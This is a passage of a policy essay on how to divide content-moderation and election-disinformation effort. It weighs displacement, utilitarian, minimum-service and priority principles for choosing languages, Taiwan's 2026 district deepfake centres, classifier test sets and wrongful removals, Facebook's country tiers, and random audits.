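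Displacement can weaken the case for the national analyst even more. Under the tighter national checks, a national attempt does expected damage of 0.9, while the same attempt on an unwatched local race does 2.4. If 14 of the 200 national attempts switched to local races, adding the analyst would raise total harm from 272 to 273. That much switching seems unlikely in politics, because someone who wants to change a government gains little from faking a town councillor. It is more plausible in fraud, where a dollar is worth the same whichever victim it comes from.

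Criminologists have studied displacement most thoroughly in hot-spot policing, which puts extra patrols on the few streets with the most crime. In 2019 Anthony Braga and colleagues reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests of hot-spot policing for the Campbell Collaboration. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests. Where researchers had also measured the surrounding streets, crime there was more likely to fall than to rise. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. They found displacement in 26% of their observations and benefits that spread to places without the measure in 27%.

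An experiment in Bogotá was less encouraging. Christopher Blattman and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned extra patrols, extra city services, both or neither to 1,919 streets. Property crime appeared to move to nearby streets, though violent crime did not. This fits the idea that people who steal for money look for another opportunity, while people who attack a rival in a fight do not.

Online fraud is also about money, and switching targets is easier online than on the street. David Weisburd and colleagues (2006) found that offenders in Jersey City's drug and prostitution markets were reluctant to leave places they knew, where they had customers and felt safe. A scammer who buys advertisements has no such ties, and when Taiwan began verifying advertisers, Meta's own system moved the blocked advertisements elsewhere. So although the reviews of hot-spot policing are good evidence that displacement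 is rarely complete, they probably understate how much to expect online. Benefits can spread online too, because an account that a platform closes after a complaint from one town can't post about the next town either.

### Most harm averted, a minimum for everyone, or the worst off first

Preventing the most harm is only one possible aim. In another invented example, a platform can hire one more moderator and has to choose which of four languages that person will cover.

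| Language | Speakers | Moderators now | Total harm | Harm per 100,000 speakers | Harm averted by one more moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 million | 400 | 1,000 | 2 | 30 |
| B | 5 million | 12 | 300 | 6 | 40 |
| C | 2 million | 3 | 400 | 20 | 25 |
| D | 50,000 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Utilitarians, who follow Jeremy Bentham in judging a policy by its total effect on welfare, would choose B. A has the most harm, but it already has 400 moderators, so adding another would prevent less harm there than in B. The weakness of this principle is that speakers of D may never get a moderator, because each year the same money would prevent more harm in some larger language.

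Someone who thinks every language should have a minimum service would choose D. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known defence of this kind of view in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), which argues that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same. Postal services work this way when they deliver to remote farms at the ordinary price. In this example, choosing D allows 39 units of harm that a moderator for B would have averted.

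A higher minimum, such as round-the-clock cover, costs much more. It takes at least 4.2 full-time moderators per language. At an assumed $30,000 a year each, that is about $13 million a year for 100 languages and almost $900 million for all of the world's 7,000 or so. Few people would defend spending the larger amount, since many of those languages hardly appear online, but someone then has to decide which languages are big enough to get the minimum.

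C has the highest harm per speaker, so it would come first for those who give priority to the worst off. Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* described a view on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, though the size of the benefit still counts. A moderator averts 40 units of harm in B and 25 in C, so on this view C comes before B if harm to its speakers gets more than 1.6 times the weight of harm to B's. John Rawls's rule of arranging things to benefit the least advantaged would give C the moderator whatever the ratio, though Rawls meant it for a society's basic institutions rather than for staffing decisions. Such a strict rule risks using up the whole budget in a place where monitoring achieves little, such as a country at war.

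Sabadin and colleagues apply a similar priority to safety classifiers. They want developers to report the gap between the best- and worst-served languages as a main result, along with the error rate in the worst-served one. Both figures are necessary because a developer could close the gap by making its English classifier worse. Parfit raised the same objection to valuing equality for its own sake, since bringing everyone down to the level of the worst off would then count as an improvement in one respect.

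The three principles agree more often than this example suggests. When a language has no moderator, adding the first moderator often averts the most harm as well. A low minimum also helps utilitarians apply their principle, because they can't estimate the harm in a language unless someone reads the content.

### Taiwan's centres in every district

Taiwan has extended its centres against election disinformation from its largest cities to every district. Before the presidential election of January 2024, head prosecutors in the six special municipalities took charge of such centres, as the Taipei Times (2023) reported. In June 2026, the Supreme Prosecutors Office told every district prosecutors' office to open one for the local elections of 28 November. The Taipei office would handle major national cases, according to Central News Agency's *Taiwan to Set Up Deepfake Response Centers for Year-End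 Local Elections* (2026). Prosecutors could publish corrections, ask platforms to remove a fake, or ask the police to have a website's address disabled.

Hsu Hsin-ying, an opposition lawmaker with a personal stake as a candidate for head of Hsinchu County, complained in July that the police kept all their deepfake forensic software at the national Criminal Investigation Bureau, although a candidate would report a fake to the local station first. Hsu asked what would happen if a hundred cases arrived on one day in the last week of the campaign (廖, 2026, *揭深偽鑑識「中央有技術、地方沒招數」漏洞 徐欣瑩質疑：影響年底選舉恐動搖民主*).

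The police figures show no sign of such a rush. Police had received 251 reports of election disinformation by 16 November and 316 by the final count, announced on 3 December. Even if all 65 additional reports came before the vote, that is between five and six a day, and most of them did not involve deepfakes. The police identified 21 deepfakes in the whole campaign, 13 of which fell under the election law (林, 2026, *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads*).

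Taiwan has 22 district prosecutors' offices, so this comes to about one deepfake per district. With so few cases, it was sensible to keep the forensic tools in one place. If each district had had its own software and trained examiner, both would have been idle nearly all the time, and an examiner who sees one case per election gets little practice. A central team can also send all its examiners to whichever county has a crisis.

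However, the 21 cases may reflect what local officers were able to recognise, since an officer who doesn't suspect a video won't send it to be tested. 洪 (2026) reports in *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* that an investigation by BBC Verify and The Reporter, a Taiwanese news outlet, found more than 500 fake videos from a single network linked to China. The two counts are compatible, because one police case can cover many videos and the network mainly attacked prominent figures such as President Lai Ching-te.

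A local office has the advantage in noticing harms. In Yunlin, a largely rural county, a deepfake about the private life of the candidate Liu Chien-kuo spread through local chat groups, and the district's prosecutors opened a case, according to 三立新聞網's *AI深偽造假「劉建國情史」網路瘋傳！雲檢要查了* (2026). Officials and fact-checkers can see little of what is shared in closed groups on LINE, Taiwan's most popular messaging app, as Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan steps up AI defenses as China election interference fears grow* points out. They depend on group members to tell them, and people may find it easier to approach an office in their own county.

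Taiwan's weakest step may have been acting on deepfakes. Under a 2023 law, a candidate can ask the police to examine a suspected deepfake and, if they confirm it, demand that platforms remove it within two days. The election commission had received no such requests by May 2026. Lin (2026), in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, blames the law's narrow scope. It protects only candidates and parties to recall votes, and only after the official notice of an election, typically 40 to 120 days before the vote. The police must also establish that the material is fake, which they could not do for a video of a deputy premier in 2023. Candidates must also pay for the examination.

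One campaign did try to use the law. According to *控AI深偽影片抹黑 陳素月競選團隊報案* (劉, 2026), the team of Chen Su-yueh, a candidate for head of Changhua County, reported a deepfake to the police in September and demanded its removal within two days. Three weeks later Lin still counted no official requests, perhaps because the demand had not gone through the full procedure. The law does not compel the removal of false text or still pictures. Changing these rules, or paying for the examinations, might have prevented more harm than additional software.

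Police figures also suggest how a district centre should spend its time. Chew (2026) reported in *Tackling doubt and distrust* that the most common type of disinformation was smears of candidates and people close to them. The table combines the cases up to 16 November, from Newtalk's *全國選舉假訊息共受理251件 直轄市長占14件* (2026), with candidate numbers from 台灣好新聞's *2026九合一大選候選人完成登記 中選會：26名中配參選* (2026). It covers all kinds of disinformation, including anonymous letters and leaflets.

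| Office | Candidates | Recorded cases | Cases per 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of a special municipality | 23 | 14 | 61 |
| Head of another city or county | 58 | 25 | 43 |
| Councillor in a special municipality | 610 | 59 | 10 |
| Village or neighbourhood chief | 14,100 | 78 | 0.6 |

Village chief races had the most cases in total but by far the fewest per candidate. Monitoring the 81 candidates in the top two rows would have found up to 39 cases, compared with an average of less than one for 81 village candidates. It makes sense for a centre to search for cases in the big races, but for village chief races it would do better to wait for complaints and answer them quickly. Underreporting is unlikely to change this advice, because the rates per candidate would be equal only if the police were almost 90 times as likely to hear about a case in the top two rows as about one in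 a village race.

Taiwan's six largest cities had centres before the 2024 election, and the other districts got theirs in 2026. Researchers could test whether the new centres helped by comparing how much faster corrections became in each group. The number of recorded cases would be a poor measure, since new centres should make it rise.

### Test sets and worldwide checks

Test sets written by native speakers are among the cheapest options. Sabadin and colleagues' minimum of about 200 cases applies to every combination of language, type of harm and type of error. A set that covered hate speech, scams, grooming and coercion, with harmful messages and harmless look-alikes for each, would need about 1,600 cases per language. If each case took half an hour to write and check, at the $19 to $54 an hour that an earlier project paid, the set would cost roughly $15,000 to $43,000 per language. Sets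 for a hundred languages would cost between $1.5 million and $4.3 million, plus the cost of regular updates as slang and scams change.

A test set shows a developer where a classifier fails, but preventing harm also requires somebody to pay for better training data. Such spending seems to work, since IndicGuard came close to its English scores in ten Indian languages after it was trained in each of them, at least on translated tests. Sabadin and colleagues recommend funding data on scams, grooming and coercion, and want communities rather than a single vendor to control the test sets.

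Checks that apply in every country at once leave offenders no unchecked country to move to, which removes most of the displacement term from the sum. Meta put the cost of verifying all its advertisers at about $2 billion, hundreds of times the cost of the test sets, but the benefit could also be far larger. If Meta earns $16 billion a year from fraudulent advertisements, the people who respond to them probably lose more than that, because scammers will not keep paying for advertisements that bring in less than they cost. Preventing 29% of those losses, the largest immediate effect in Meta's tests, would then save people more than $4.6 billion a year.

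The revenue Meta would lose explains its reluctance better than the cost of the checks. That loss matters less to society, since part of that revenue is money scammers took from their victims. But the checks would hurt small businesses that struggle to prove their identity, especially in countries where many people lack official documents.

### How Facebook ranked countries

Platforms already divide their safety effort, usually without publishing how. At the end of 2019, Facebook sorted countries into tiers by how much protection their elections would get, as Casey Newton reported in *The Verge* in 2021 from leaked documents. Brazil, India and the United States were in the top tier, with "war rooms" and constant monitoring. Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy were in the second tier, and 22 more countries were in the third. In all other countries, Facebook would act on election material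 only if moderators escalated it.

A company with limited staff has to choose where to focus, and ranking countries can be reasonable because an election in India affects more people than one in Malta. But another leaked figure suggests that the next hour of work averted less harm in the top tier than it would have lower down. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Facebook's staff and contractors spent 3.2 million hours dealing with false or misleading information in 2020, and 13% of those hours went to material from outside the United States. About a tenth of Facebook's users were American, so Facebook spent roughly 60 times as many hours per user in the United States as elsewhere.

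Facebook replied that the figures left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. Americans may also have been exposed to more political falsehood in an election year. But the split was efficient only if the last hour spent on the United States averted as much harm as an additional hour would have in countries that received hardly any. Newton also found that Facebook had no misinformation classifiers for Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia, even though it counted them among the countries at highest risk, so its spending there did not match its own estimate of the danger.

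These documents are several years old and give little information about how Meta divides its effort now. A regulator could ask Meta for its current hours of review per country, alongside its own current estimates of risk.

### Wrongful removals

More monitoring can harm the people it is meant to protect. Sabadin and colleagues warn that making a classifier more sensitive in a low-resource language, without the data to tell abuse from ordinary speech, silences more of its speakers. In their tests, the small Qwen3Guard model labeled messages as safe, controversial or unsafe. It flagged 40 to 50% of harmless messages that resembled harmful ones in ten languages when they counted only the unsafe label, and 78 to 85% when they also counted the controversial label.

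The marginal sum should therefore also include the harm from wrongful removals. Suppose a queue contains 1,000 suspicious-looking Hindi messages written in Latin script, of which 100 are hateful. At the error rates Sabadin and colleagues measured, PolyGuard would flag 60 of the hateful messages and about 510 of the harmless ones. Automatic removal would delete more than eight harmless messages for every hateful one, so it would be worthwhile only if leaving a hateful message up did over eight times as much damage as deleting a harmless one.

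Sabadin and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to people who speak them. This requires having such reviewers, so for some languages platforms have to hire two reviewers before making the classifier more sensitive. They also advise platforms not to treat a lack of flags as evidence that nothing harmful happened when the classifier barely supports the language.

### Monitoring as surveillance

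In July 2026 Wei Chun-yu, a satirist and former official of the opposition Kuomintang, released a video about a scandal over contaminated cooking oil. In it, the contaminant introduces itself as a carcinogen in a voice almost identical to President Lai's. Wei said police came to his home within two days and asked whether he had made the video and would take it down. The police said officers had only verified facts and had never asked him to remove it. Lin reports that the video stayed online, while the Kuomintang accused the government of selective enforcement and attempted censorship.

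Few viewers can have believed that the president was really confessing to being benzopyrene. A satirist who expects a visit like the disputed one may decide not to publish, whoever was right about what happened. Hsu raised a related worry about the police teams set up to investigate disinformation. Prosecutors and judges may need months to separate false claims from fair comment, but the teams would have to do it in hours, during a campaign in which the ruling party was competing.

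Closed chat groups are hard to monitor because they are private, so the risk is greatest where monitoring is thinnest. Reading them would expose thousands of ordinary conversations for each fake found. Sabadin and colleagues favour classifiers that judge behaviour across a whole conversation, but acknowledge that these have the same drawback. A less intrusive method is to let members forward suspicious messages. Cofacts, a volunteer project in Taiwan, runs a LINE chatbot for this purpose, and the police recommended it to voters. It receives only what people choose to send, so it will miss fakes that nobody doubts.

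### Random audits

Dividing safety effort by recorded incidents can preserve old mistakes, because places with more monitors record more of their incidents. Suppose two districts have the same number of incidents, but one has eight monitors and the other has two. If each monitor finds five incidents a year, the districts will record 40 and 10. A government that assigns monitors in proportion to these records will repeat the same split every year.

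The result can also get worse over time. Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2018) modelled police who patrol wherever they have recorded the most crime and record crime mainly where they patrol. Even when two areas had similar crime rates, the model eventually sent nearly all patrols to one of them. Facebook's lowest tier was open to a similar problem. If the company looks at a country's election only when moderators raise an issue, a country with few moderators will seem not to need more.

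Random audits break this loop. Instead of searching only where past incidents occurred, a monitoring body sets aside part of its budget, perhaps a tenth, for places it picks by lottery:

1. It lists all the districts or languages it is responsible for, including those with no recorded incidents.
2. It draws some from each group at random, with a known probability.
3. It searches each one equally thoroughly, with people who read the language and know the area.
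4. It divides the number of incidents found in each group by the probability of selection.

For example, a country might have 20 large districts and 300 small ones, and audit ten of the large ones and 15 of the small ones. If the auditors find 30 fakes in the large districts and six in the small ones, the national estimates are 60 fakes in large districts and 120 in small ones, because the audit covered half of the large districts but only 5% of the small ones. The small districts then have the higher estimate even though the auditors found fewer fakes there. With only six fakes found, the true number in small districts could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 260, but even this rough estimate is more informative than a record showing no fakes because nobody looked.

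Brazil has used a lottery of this kind against corruption. From 2003 its federal comptroller drew small and medium-sized municipalities at random and audited their spending of federal money. The audits measured corruption and also deterred it. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2018) estimated that an audit reduced later corruption in a municipality by about 8%, mainly because politicians became more afraid of legal consequences. In an earlier study, Ferraz and Finan had found that the audits hurt corrupt mayors more at elections where there was a local radio station to report the results.

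Audits would be a weaker deterrent to deepfakes, because someone posting anonymously from abroad has less to fear from an auditor than a mayor does. They would still be useful for estimating the number of attempts $a$, at least outside private groups, and also the success rate $s$ if the auditors record how long each fake went unnoticed.
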